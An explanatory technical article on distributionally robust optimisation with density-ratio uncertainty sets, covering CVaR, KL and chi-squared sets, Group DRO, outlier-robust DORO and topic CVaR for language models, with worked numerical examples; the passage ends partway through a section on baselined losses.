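# Distributionally robust optimisation with density-ratio uncertainty sets: its assumptions, and how they are relaxed in training neural language models

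## Training against the worst case by reweighting the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a statistical model, such as a neural network, to perform acceptably on a collection of data distributions and not only on the one that produced its training examples. Ordinary training makes the average error small, while DRO makes the error small on whichever distribution in the collection is worst for the model. The statistician Abraham Wald formalised the idea of ranking decisions by their worst outcome between 1939 and 1950. With large models, the hard part is deciding which distributions belong in the collection and finding the worst of them at every training step. A large family of methods does both by weighting the training examples, and these weights are exactly ratios of probabilities.

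### What an average can hide

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Examples are pairs (x, y), an input such as a film review and a label such as "positive", and they come from a training distribution p. On each pair a model with parameters θ incurs a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ideally one would minimise the expected loss under p, written E_p[loss]. Nobody knows p, so ERM minimises the plain average over the n training pairs instead:

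(1/n) · [loss(x₁, y₁) + … + loss(xₙ, yₙ)]

ERM weights every example equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to group A and 10% to group B, and a model has a loss of 0.2 on A and 2.0 on B. The average loss is 0.38, which looks fine. But if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14, so the model does badly on B. If half the inputs in deployment come from B, the average loss rises to 1.1, almost three times the training average. ERM does little to correct this, because lowering the loss on A by 0.01 reduces the training average as much as lowering the loss on B by 0.09.

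In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) built a data set that makes this failure almost total. They started from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and added the meaningless opener "so ," to 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones in the training and validation data. For example, "I hated this movie" becomes "so , I hated this movie". The resulting data set, BiasedSST, has four groups, one for each combination of label and opener. If the two labels are equally common, each of the rare combinations (positive with the opener, negative without it) makes up 2.5% of the training data.

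A classifier that answered "negative" exactly when the review contained "so ," and ignored everything else would be right on 95% of such data and wrong on every example in the rare groups. Michel and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with ERM that averaged 95.09% accuracy overall and 2.15% on its worst group across five runs, close to the 95% and 0% this rule would score. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of the test set is called robust accuracy, and it is the main measure in this literature.

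Descriptions of BiasedSST differ on which label the opener usually accompanies. The follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022), ties it to positive labels in the main text. But its appendix counts positive sentences with the opener as only 2.5% of the training data, which fits the 2021 description. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also reports the opener in 95% of negative and 5% of positive reviews.

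### The min-max objective

DRO replaces the average with a game between two players:

min over θ of ( max over q in Q of E_q[loss] )

The collection Q is the uncertainty set, q is one distribution in it, and E_q[loss] is the expected loss when the examples come from q. The inner maximum is the expected loss on the distribution in Q where the current model does worst, and researchers call the player that chooses this distribution the adversary. The outer minimum is over θ, which is adjusted to reduce this worst-case loss.

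This buys a guarantee that takes one line to prove. A maximum over Q is at least as large as the value at any single member of Q, so if the test distribution lies in Q,

E_test[loss] ≤ max over q in Q of E_q[loss].

If training reduces the right-hand side to 0.7, the expected loss cannot exceed 0.7 on any distribution in Q, including those nobody tested separately. There is no guarantee outside Q. The inequality also applies to exact expectations, while training uses estimates from a finite sample.

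If Q contains every mixture of groups A and B, the worst mixture is always a single group, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the two group losses. DRO then minimises the larger of the two. The model above, with losses of 0.2 and 2.0, has a worst case of 2.0. A second model, with losses of 0.6 and 0.7, has a lower worst case of 0.7 but a higher average of 0.61, so DRO selects it, whereas ERM selects the first model. Which model is better depends on how likely mixtures rich in B are, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

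Michel and colleagues (2022) require that Q cover the test distributions of interest and that some model achieve a low loss on all of Q at once. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) gives an example of how badly the second requirement can fail. Suppose a task has two labels, and Q contains both p and a distribution that swaps the labels. Only the distribution has changed, but the two tasks contradict each other. If the usual label is correct 90% of the time under p, it is correct 10% of the time under the swapped distribution. The best model for p alone gives the usual label a probability of 0.9 and has a loss of 0.33 under p, but 2.08 under the swap. The best that DRO can do is to give each label a probability of one half, which makes the model perfectly robust, with a loss of 0.69 under both distributions, but means it has learned nothing about which label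 is correct.

A designer can build Q from groups that matter in practice, such as dialects or demographic categories, but this requires labels on the training data. Michel and colleagues call labelling demographic attributes "an expensive and ethically fraught endeavour". Without labels, the designer has to define Q analytically, usually as the set of distributions close to p in some sense.

### From a distribution to a set of weights

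The objective as written calls for examples from q, and there are none, only examples from p. A short calculation gets around this. Write the expectation as a sum over all possible examples, and multiply and divide by p:

E_q[loss] = Σ q · loss = Σ p · (q/p) · loss = E_p[r · loss], where r = q/p.

The density ratio r, also called the likelihood ratio or importance weight, is how many times more probable an example is under q than under p. In practice, we estimate the right-hand side by averaging r · loss over the training set, so we search for worst-case weights instead of a worst-case distribution.

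The function r has to meet three conditions for this to work:

- r is never negative, because probabilities are not.
- E_p[r] = 1. The probabilities under q have to sum to one, and Σ p · r is that sum. Without this condition the adversary could raise the weighted loss without limit by scaling up all the weights together, and would learn nothing about where the model is weak.
- q gives no probability to anything that p excludes. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity. Where p is zero the division has no meaning, and no training example exists to carry the weight.

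A breach of the last condition is easy to miss, because the weighted average can still be computed. If a tenth of q falls on text that p excludes, the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, and the loss on that tenth is left out of the average. Reweighting therefore offers no protection against kinds of test text that could never have appeared in the training data. Other uncertainty sets avoid this restriction. A Wasserstein set, for example, limits how far probability has to move from one example to another. But it needs a sensible distance between examples, and Michel points out that there is no obvious way to measure how similar two sentences are.

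If the two groups shift from 90:10 to 50:50, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for every example in A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for every example in B. The weights average 0.9 · 0.56 + 0.1 · 5 = 1, as required. The first model's weighted loss is 0.9 · 0.56 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 5 · 2.0 = 1.1. This equals its loss on a 50:50 test set, so we can compute that loss without collecting one.

The evaluation on BiasedSST uses the same arithmetic. Michel and colleagues put the opener on half the test sentences of each label, so that every group is large enough to measure. They then weight the group accuracies back to the training proportions before averaging, by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for the common combinations and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for the rare ones. Weighting the training data to match the balanced test data would instead take factors of about 0.53 for the common combinations and 10 for the rare ones.

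### Measuring and naming shifts

"Close to p" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, under q, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log r] = E_p[r · log r]

KL(q‖p) is zero when q and p are the same and grows as q concentrates on things that are rare under p. For the move from 90:10 to 50:50, it is 0.5 · log 0.56 + 0.5 · log 5 ≈ 0.51, using natural logarithms. For the move from BiasedSST's training proportions to the balanced ones, it is about 0.83. The order of the two distributions matters, and the reverse formula, KL(p‖q), gives 0.37 for the first of these shifts. If q gives any probability to something that p excludes, KL(q‖p) is infinite, so any finite limit on it ensures absolute continuity.

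Perplexity is a related quantity for language models, which assign a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then exponentiating the average. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over 50 candidates each time.

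In a subpopulation shift, the training and test distributions mix the same groups in different proportions. If the groups don't overlap, and group k has share α_k in training and β_k at test time, then r = β_k/α_k for every example in group k. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The label terms then cancel from the ratio, leaving r = q(x)/p(x), so two examples with the same input and different labels must get the same weight. A set restricted to covariate shifts would therefore exclude the label-swapping distribution above. Michel also lists label shift, where the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not, and concept shift, where the distribution of labels given the input changes but the distribution of inputs does not.

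These categories overlap less neatly on real data than in theory. BiasedSST is a subpopulation shift by construction, but it is also a covariate shift only to the extent that a review's words determine its label. Some reviews are ambiguous, such as this negative example from the 2022 paper's appendix: "so, an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss." If a sentence could equally well be positive or negative, putting "so ," in front of it makes the negative label 95% likely in the training data but leaves it 50% likely in the balanced test data. For such sentences, the opener is real evidence of the label in training, so a model that uses it is not making a mistake under p.

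### The toxicity data and the oracle

BiasedSST is artificial, and its single planted cue is much cleaner than the cues found in real data. For a more realistic test, Michel and colleagues used toxicity detection, where Sap and others had found that toxic labels correlate with markers of dialects spoken by minority groups. They used two collections of tweets. DWMW17 has about 25,000, labelled hate speech (6%), offensive (76%) or neither (18%). FDCL18 has about 100,000, labelled hateful (5%), abusive (27%), normal (54%) or spam (14%).

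Neither dataset records the dialect of its tweets, so an automatic classifier tags each one as White-aligned, African American, Hispanic or Other English. Each combination of dialect tag and label forms a group, giving 12 groups in DWMW17 and 16 in FDCL18. When computing robust accuracy, the researchers merge all groups with fewer than 100 test examples into one. Sap and colleagues report that the tags correlate highly with self-reported race, but the classifier can still mislabel tweets, so the worst group's accuracy may partly reflect tagging errors.

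The same papers include a comparison model, Oracle DRO, which is trained with the group label of every example to show what is achievable. It keeps one weight per group. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the classifier on the weighted loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the ideal end point as equal loss in every group, provided the groups have equal label noise. If a group has many wrong labels, either its loss will stay high or the model will overfit to the errors.

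| Test bed | ERM, robust accuracy | ERM, average | Oracle DRO, robust accuracy | Oracle DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedSST | 2.15% | 95.09% | 67.71% | 77.91% |
| DWMW17 | 53.19% | 69.44% | 74.50% | 65.79% |
| FDCL18 | 19.57% | 81.56% | 55.23% | 72.43% |

These are means over five runs from Michel and colleagues. Knowing the groups greatly improves accuracy on the worst one but lowers average accuracy on every dataset, by 17 points on BiasedSST. The DWMW17 averages are surprisingly low, since labelling every tweet offensive would score about 76% if the test set has the same label shares as the whole collection. Either the average weights the classes differently or the classifiers are weak.

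Besides its training weights, the oracle has the advantage of using group labels on the validation data to decide which version of the model to keep. When the researchers selected the ERM model the same way, its robust accuracy on FDCL18 rose from 19.57% to 34.07% with no change to the training objective, though this selection method made no difference on DWMW17.

Other methods can exceed Oracle DRO's robust accuracy, so it is better treated as a strong reference point than as the upper bound Michel and colleagues take it to be. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, Wu and colleagues report 73.5% for their own method and 69.1% for Oracle DRO. Their method also synthesises new examples for the small groups, which reweighting alone cannot do.

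Without group labels, the three conditions on r allow too many distributions. The label-swapping distribution satisfies all three, with a ratio of 9 on the unusual labels and 1/9 on the rest. Capping r below 9 would exclude it, but would also exclude the balanced version of BiasedSST, which needs a ratio of 10. Another option is to limit what r may depend on, for instance only the topic of a text or only its input. r must also be computed, although p is unknown and the worst-case weights change whenever the model does. Finally, a large network can often fit every training example whatever its weight, so it is unclear whether the weights affect what the network learns.

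## Limits on how large the ratio may be: CVaR, KL and chi-squared sets

The simplest way to narrow the uncertainty set is to limit how large the density ratio r can be, while leaving the adversary free to choose which examples get the weight. Most work uses one of three limits:

- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each ratio separately: r ≤ 1/α, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1.
- A KL set caps the divergence from p: E_p[r · log r] ≤ κ.
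- A chi-squared set caps the average squared distance between the ratio and 1: E_p[(r − 1)²] ≤ ρ. Many papers put a factor of ½ in front of the expectation, so their ρ is half of this one.

The ratio must still be non-negative and average 1 under p. The KL and chi-squared limits apply only to averages, so examples can have very large ratios if they are rare enough. Both limits define f-divergence sets, which keep E_p[f(r)] below a limit for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The CVaR set is also an f-divergence set, with f equal to zero up to 1/α and infinite above it.

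### Worst-case weights for five sentences

Suppose the training data consist of five equally likely sentences, and the current model has losses of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 on them. ERM gives each sentence a weight of 0.2, for an average loss of 1. The adversary raises this average by moving weight towards the last sentence, and how it does so depends on which of the three limits applies.

Under CVaR the adversary gives the sentence with the highest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then moves to the next highest. With α = 0.2 the cap is r ≤ 5, so all the weight can go on the last sentence and the worst-case loss is 3. With α = 0.4 no sentence can have a weight above 0.5. Half the weight goes on the last sentence and half on the sentences with a loss of 1, for a worst-case loss of 2. CVaR is therefore the average loss on the worst fraction α of the data. The same number comes out of a minimisation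 over a single variable η:

CVaR = min over η of ( η + (1/α) · E_p[max(loss − η, 0)] )

The best η is the loss at the boundary of the worst fraction α. For α = 0.4 it is 1, and the formula gives 1 + 2.5 · 0.4 = 2. This kind of reformulation, called a dual, replaces the adversary's maximisation with a minimisation, so training can minimise over θ and η together instead of solving a min-max problem.

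For the chi-squared set, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give worst-case ratios that are zero below a threshold η and rise in a straight line above it:

r = max(loss − η, 0) / E_p[max(loss − η, 0)]

With ρ = 1.2 the threshold is 0, and because the average loss is 1, the ratios equal the losses. The last sentence gets a weight of 0.6, the two before it keep 0.2 each, and the worst-case loss is 2.2. With ρ = 2 the threshold rises to about 0.61, the last sentence gets about 0.75 of the weight, and the worst-case loss is about 2.51. As long as no loss lies below the threshold, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. Training with a small chi-squared set is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on uneven losses.

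### The exponential tilt

The KL case is easiest to derive if a price replaces the hard limit. The adversary maximises the expected loss minus τ for each unit of divergence, where τ is called the temperature. Collecting everything inside one expectation gives

E_q[loss] − τ · KL(q‖p) = −τ · E_q[ log( q / (p · exp(loss/τ)) ) ]

The product p · exp(loss/τ) is not a probability distribution, because it sums to Z = E_p[exp(loss/τ)] instead of 1. Dividing by Z makes it one:

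q* = p · exp(loss/τ) / Z

If we substitute Z · q* for the product, the adversary's objective becomes

τ · log Z − τ · KL(q‖q*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q = q*. So q* is the worst-case distribution, and the adversary's best value is τ · log Z.

At τ = 1 the five factors exp(loss) are 1, 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 20.09. Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.036, 0.036, 0.099, 0.099 and 0.73. The expected loss is about 2.39, and the KL divergence is about 0.68. Every sentence keeps some weight, whereas the CVaR and chi-squared limits give some sentences none. A very high temperature gives nearly the same result as ERM, and a temperature near zero puts almost all the weight on the last sentence.

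The hard limit follows from the same identity. For any q with KL(q‖p) ≤ κ and any τ > 0, the expected loss is at most τκ + τ · log Z. The smallest of these upper bounds is exact:

max over q of E_q[loss] = min over τ > 0 of ( τκ + τ · log E_p[exp(loss/τ)] )

The best τ is normally the one whose tilt has a KL divergence of exactly κ. With κ = 0.68, the right-hand side is about 2.56 at τ = 0.5, 2.39 at τ = 1 and 2.70 at τ = 2, so the minimum agrees with the direct calculation. Ben-Tal and others (2013) and Hu and Hong (2013) used this kind of duality to make f-divergence sets tractable.

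In all three cases the worst-case weight depends on an example only through its loss, which is why the approach is called nonparametric DRO. If a sentence in a rare dialect and a sentence with the wrong label both have a loss of 3, they receive the same weight.

### What a given radius lets in

The numbers α, κ and ρ are easier to interpret as fractions of the data. Suppose q is the training distribution restricted to a fraction α of the data. Then r is 1/α on that part and 0 elsewhere, so the KL divergence is log(1/α) and the chi-squared distance is 1/α − 1. Levy and colleagues show that no distribution with r ≤ 1/α exceeds either value. A KL limit of log 10, about 2.30, therefore admits any tenth of the data.

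When Michel and colleagues compare models on validation data, they reject any adversary whose estimated KL divergence exceeds log 10, about 2.30. On BiasedSST, the balanced test mixture is well within this limit, with a divergence of about 0.83. But each rare group makes up only a fortieth of the training data, so a distribution containing just one of them has a divergence of log 40, about 3.69. The robust accuracy reported in the results table is measured on a single group of this kind, so it is not guaranteed even if a model performs well against every adversary within the limit.

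CVaR, KL and chi-squared sets that all include the uniform distribution over any tenth of the data can still differ greatly in which other distributions they include. The table below gives the most weight each set allows on the worst 1% of examples.

| Set | Smallest limit that admits every tenth | Most weight on the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | r ≤ 10 | 10% |
| Chi-squared | E_p[(r − 1)²] ≤ 9 | 31% |
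| KL | E_p[r · log r] ≤ 2.30 | 64% |

If the worst 1% of a dataset is mostly junk, both the divergence and its radius matter a great deal. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) sets the chi-squared radius for a smallest group of share α at (1/α − 1)². For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, this is 81, although 9 would be enough. The larger radius still gives a valid upper bound on the worst group's loss, but it lets the adversary put about 91% of the weight on the worst 1% of the data.

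### What a finite sample can guarantee

The calculations above assume that p is known, but training has only a sample from it. For chi-squared sets, Duchi and Namkoong's theory, as summarised by Levy and colleagues, shows that about ρ² · d/ε² examples are enough for the worst-case loss on the sample to come within ε of its true value, where d is the number of parameters. This holds for every model in the class at once, so the model that does best on the sample is close to the best in the class. Leaving constants aside, the theorem would require a hundred examples per parameter for ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Large networks are usually trained on far fewer, so the theorem does little to explain how they behave.

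The proof measures the size of the model class with covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to approximate every member of the class at every input. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, point out that this count can be infinite for very simple classifiers, such as those that answer "yes" inside an interval of the number line and "no" outside it. Any two such classifiers disagree completely somewhere. They use Rademacher complexity instead, which measures how well a class can fit random signs on the sample. (Their worked bounds for linear models and small networks still go through covering numbers.)

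Their result covers a family of divergences with a parameter k. Chi-squared is k = 2, KL is the limit as k falls to 1, and CVaR is the limit as k goes to infinity. The gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks as n^(−1/(2k*)), where k* = k/(k − 1). For chi-squared this is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. For very large k it approaches the usual n^(−1/2), where four times as much is enough. As k approaches 1 the exponent goes to zero, so the theorem gives no rate for KL. This fits the table above, since the KL worst case can depend heavily on rare examples, and a sample contains few of those. The theorem also assumes bounded losses, while the negative logarithm of a probability has no upper bound.

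### Weights computed on a mini-batch

Neural networks train on mini-batches, small random samples that change at every step. This does no harm in ERM, because the average loss on a random batch is correct on average. The worst-case loss computed on a batch, however, is too low on average. If we draw batches from the five sentences and compute CVaR at α = 0.2 inside each one, the result averages 1 for batches of one sentence, 1.56 for two, 2.33 for five and 2.52 for ten, while the true value is 3. Batches that miss the last sentence give less than 3, and no batch can give more than 3 to compensate.

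The exponential tilt has the same problem because its normaliser Z is estimated from the batch. At τ = 1, a sentence with a loss of 1 has a ratio of 0.49 when Z is computed over all five sentences, but 1.46 when Z is computed over a batch of the first four, so the adversary raises the sentence's weight when it should lower it. Michel and colleagues reduce the error by averaging Z over several recent batches. Averaging over too few may still miss rare examples with large weights, while averaging over too many includes losses from an outdated model.

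Levy and colleagues prove that the batch estimate is never too high on average for any set in this family. In the dual, the full objective has to use a single η for all the data, while each batch gets its own best η, which can only lower the result. They also bound the shortfall. For batches of n examples and losses between 0 and B, it is at most a constant times

- B/√(αn) for CVaR,
- B · √((1 + ρ) · log n / n) for a chi-squared limit, and
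- B²/(λn) for a chi-squared penalty with price λ.

These bounds are nearly the best possible when the loss takes only two values. If the losses are spread out smoothly, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for every set in the family, including KL, whatever the set's size.

Levy and colleagues found that using small batches caused less error in practice than the bounds suggest. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using handwritten digits mixed with a few typed ones and, separately, the image collection ImageNet. Batches of more than 10 usually left only a small error in the final objective, except with the chi-squared limit on digits. Batches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2% of the optimum with 9 to 36 times less computation than using all the data at every step. The estimated worst-case loss was still too low, as the theory predicts, but minimising it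 led to nearly the same model. Both problems are convex, so it isn't clear that the error would also be small for a deep network trained from scratch.

### The charge of pessimism

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that f-divergence DRO can end up with the same classifier as ERM, even when all the computation is exact.

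Their first theorem concerns the error rate, which is a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The adversary now has only two kinds of example to choose between. It gains nothing by weighting some errors more than others, because f is convex and evening out the weights within each kind never increases the divergence. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the total error rate e. For a chi-squared set it is

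e + √(ρ · e · (1 − e)), up to a maximum of 1

This increases with e, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest ordinary error.

In BiasedSST, for example, a rule that looks only for "so ," is wrong on 5% of the training distribution, namely all of the rare groups. Suppose another classifier is wrong on 10% of every group. With ρ = 1, the worst-case errors are about 27% and 40% respectively, so DRO selects the rule, although its robust accuracy is 0% and the other classifier's is 90%. Raising ρ doesn't help. At ρ = 19, the adversary can put all its weight on the errors of either classifier, so both worst-case errors are 100%. The adversary is meant to upweight neglected groups, but with free weights it upweights whatever the model gets wrong, whether or not the errors have anything in common.

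Hu and colleagues prove a second theorem for the smooth losses that training uses in place of the error rate. It requires a differentiable f, exact knowledge of p, a model class that contains every possible function, and a loss from a family that includes the usual cross-entropy. Under these conditions, DRO predicts the most probable label under p wherever the worst-case distribution has any weight. It may make the model less confident on an ambiguous review, but it won't change the predicted label. The proof is by contradiction. If the model preferred the less probable label for some input, the adversary must have given that label the larger ratio. But the model has a smaller loss on the label it prefers, so the adversary could increase the expected loss by moving weight to the other label.

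A third theorem covers real models, which are limited and are trained on finite data. It shows that a stationary point of DRO (a solution where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one whose gradient grows faster as the prediction gets worse. This result is weaker than the other two. A limited model trained on a steeper loss can make different predictions, so DRO and ERM do not always return the same classifier. For binary classification, the theorem still shows that DRO solves another version of the ordinary problem on p. It does not extend the same criticism to regression, where the training loss is also the loss that matters at test time.

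The experiments in the same paper mostly support the criticism. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers in 12 settings with a KL limit of 0.5, then measured the worst error under changes in the proportions of classes or sub-categories. DRO with free weights had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all 12, though sometimes only slightly. Its worst-case error was higher in nine, the same in one and lower in two. Their remedy is to give all examples in a group the same ratio.

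Levy and colleagues had better results. On digits, DRO lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27%, while average performance barely worsened. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by roughly 4 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. But they found that DRO improved loss much more than accuracy, as one would expect from Hu and colleagues' argument.

### Mislabelled and broken examples

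A steeper loss also makes training more sensitive to errors in the data. With the usual log loss and τ = 1, the factor exp(loss) is one divided by the probability that the model gives the recorded label. Suppose a model gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on every example of a two-label task, and 1% of the recorded labels are wrong. The wrongly labelled examples get a factor of 100 and the others about 1.01, so the wrongly labelled 1% receives half the total weight. This share grows as the model improves, reaching about 91% when the probability of the true label is 0.999.

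Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples and groups based on race and sex. CVaR and chi-squared DRO both did worse than ERM, on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser was not the cause. They then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, while both forms of DRO got much worse.

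The flipping experiment is the more convincing half of the evidence, because we know which labels are wrong. Removing the examples that ERM fits worst also removes correctly labelled but difficult ones, which may come disproportionately from small groups. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure doesn't separate outliers perfectly.

Their method, DORO, makes this removal part of training. At each step it discards the fraction ε of examples in the batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest, so the adversary can reweight only the examples that remain. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO was more accurate and more stable than plain DRO on the original COMPAS data, CelebA (a collection of face photographs) and CivilComments.

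In the five-sentence example, ε = 0.2 discards the last sentence, and the worst-case loss drops from 3 to 1. This is correct if the sentence is mislabelled, but if it is the only example of a rare dialect, DORO has discarded the data DRO was meant to protect. The theory requires ε to be at least the true share of bad data, which is usually unknown. In BiasedSST, a rare group makes up 2.5% of the data, so an ε of 5% could remove the whole group. DORO is therefore safe only when the groups that matter are clearly larger than the amount of noise, or easier to fit.

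Later work has tried to give outlier removal a stronger theoretical basis. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a DORO-style filter to a Bayesian form of DRO and proves that the result converges, provided that the filtering removes the destabilising effect of outliers as the data grow. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, doubt that f-divergence sets are a good starting point, since these sets tend to amplify extreme examples. They treat corruption of the training data and distribution shift at test time as separate problems, and use a Wasserstein set for the second. Their algorithm estimates the true worst-case objective to within an error proportional to √ε when a fraction ε of the training data has been replaced with arbitrary examples. The proof covers linear predictors with convex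 losses that grow at most linearly, so it does not apply to neural networks.

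## Holding the ratio constant within topics or groups

Discarding outliers still leaves the adversary free to choose among the examples that remain. A stricter approach sorts the data into topics or groups, such as restaurant reviews and news, and lets the adversary change only their proportions. This assumes a subpopulation shift, with the text within each topic z distributed at test time as it was in training. If each example belongs to one topic, the ratio becomes

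r(x) = [q(z) · p(x | z)] / [p(z) · p(x | z)] = q(z)/p(z)

The density of the text within each topic cancels out of the ratio, so a designer only has to count the sentences in each topic, not estimate how probable each sentence is. The set is also much smaller. With a million sentences in ten topics, the adversary chooses nine free numbers instead of 999,999. It can no longer give an ungrammatical sentence more weight than the other sentences in its topic. But the set also excludes every shift inside a topic. If "reviews" is a single topic and reviewers start writing mostly about delivery apps, no choice of topic proportions describes the change.

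Hu and colleagues, who call z a latent category, leave the grouping to the user. It can follow class labels, finer sub-categories, or the time and place of collection, since data from the same situation will probably shift together. Their proofs that DRO ends up close to ERM need weights that can differ between any two examples, so they no longer apply. For a chi-squared set that is not too large, the worst-case error is now

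e + √ρ · (standard deviation of the error rate across groups)

where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. At ρ = 1, the rule that looks only for "so ," in BiasedSST still has a worst-case error of about 27%, because its errors fill the rare groups. The classifier that errs on 10% of every group has no variation between groups, so its worst-case error drops from 40% to 10%, and DRO now selects it.

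In the same 12 settings where free weights did badly, group weights gave a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 and practically the same error in the other. On letter recognition with shifting class proportions, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%. The ordinary error rose in 11 of the 12 settings, and it nearly doubled in the letter task with shifting sub-categories, from 17.5% to 34.2%. Hu and colleagues measured the worst case over the same groups, and with the same radius, that they used in training, so the experiments show that the method works when the assumption holds but don't test whether real shifts keep the ratio constant within groups.

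### Group DRO and its update

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) puts no limit on the group proportions. The uncertainty set of its method, Group DRO, contains every mixture of the groups, so the worst-case loss is the highest group loss. Each group combines a label with the presence or absence of a misleading cue. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain words such as "never". The three labels, each with and without such words, give six groups. The smallest has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so a test set drawn only from that group has a density ratio of about 136. If each example could be weighted separately, a cap that high would let the adversary put all the weight on the 0.7% of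 examples with the highest loss, including mislabelled ones. Group DRO can allow the same ratio because the weight must be spread evenly over the whole group.

The adversary's weights follow an exponentiated-gradient update, the rule behind Oracle DRO in the toxicity experiments. If L_g is the current loss on group g and s is a step size,

q_g ← q_g · exp(s · L_g) / Σ_k q_k · exp(s · L_k)

If groups A and B have constant losses of 0.2 and 2.0, equal starting weights and s = 0.1, B's weight is 54% after one step, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty. In training, the losses change because the model improves on B as B's weight grows. Each step is an exponential tilt with temperature 1/s, but it tilts the previous weights instead of the training proportions, so the effects accumulate and nothing pulls the weights back towards p.

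A random batch may contain no example from a rare group. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) address this by drawing a group with probability q_g, taking one example from it, and dividing that example's loss by q_g, so that the input to the update is correct on average. For m groups, their bound on the remaining error is smaller than the bound for Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm by a factor of at least about √m. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on a close variant of theirs by more than a constant factor. Finally, they consider capping the group weights so that a few unusual groups cannot dominate training.

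Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, let the number of examples vary from round to round, as it might when human reviewers supply the labels. With m groups, about m · log m/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best possible worst-group loss, or roughly 2,300 for ten groups and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. All of these guarantees assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Sagawa and colleagues also found that large networks need strong regularisation before Group DRO helps much.

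### Topic CVaR

Training data for language models often has no group labels, so *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) derives the groups from the text. It uses latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. LDA gives every word in a sentence a topic, and the sentence goes to the topic with the highest total probability. Oren and colleagues chose ten topics because this produced stable clusters of sentences with similar meanings.

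Their method, topic CVaR, caps each topic's weight at p(z)/α. As in ordinary CVaR, the adversary fills the caps in order of loss, starting with the highest. Suppose reviews, sport and politics make up 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 of the data, with average losses of 40, 30 and 60 per sentence. At α = 0.2 the caps are 1, 3.5 and 0.5. Politics has the highest loss and takes its full 0.5. Reviews come next and could take 1, but only 0.5 is left. Sport gets nothing. The weights are therefore 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the worst-case loss is 50, against an average of 35. (Oren and colleagues' own example has 0.8 in place of 0.7, so its proportions sum to 1.1, but the weights come out the same.)

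The model then takes an ordinary gradient step, scaled by the ratio for the sentence's topic:

θ ← θ − s · [q(z)/p(z)] · ∇loss(x)

In the example, the ratio is 2.5 for reviews, 0 for sport and 5 for politics, so the model would learn nothing from 70% of its data until the topics' losses changed order. To stabilise training, Oren and colleagues keep every ratio at 0.1 or above and replace each topic's loss with a moving average over recent steps. They also never set α below 0.2, because smaller values made the gradients unstable.

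### The baselined loss

Some topics are harder to predict than others, however good the model. Politics may have a loss of 60 only because its sentences are long and varied, in which case extra weight on politics achieves little. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract the log loss of the best possible model for the topic:

baselined loss = log p(x | z) − log p_θ(x)

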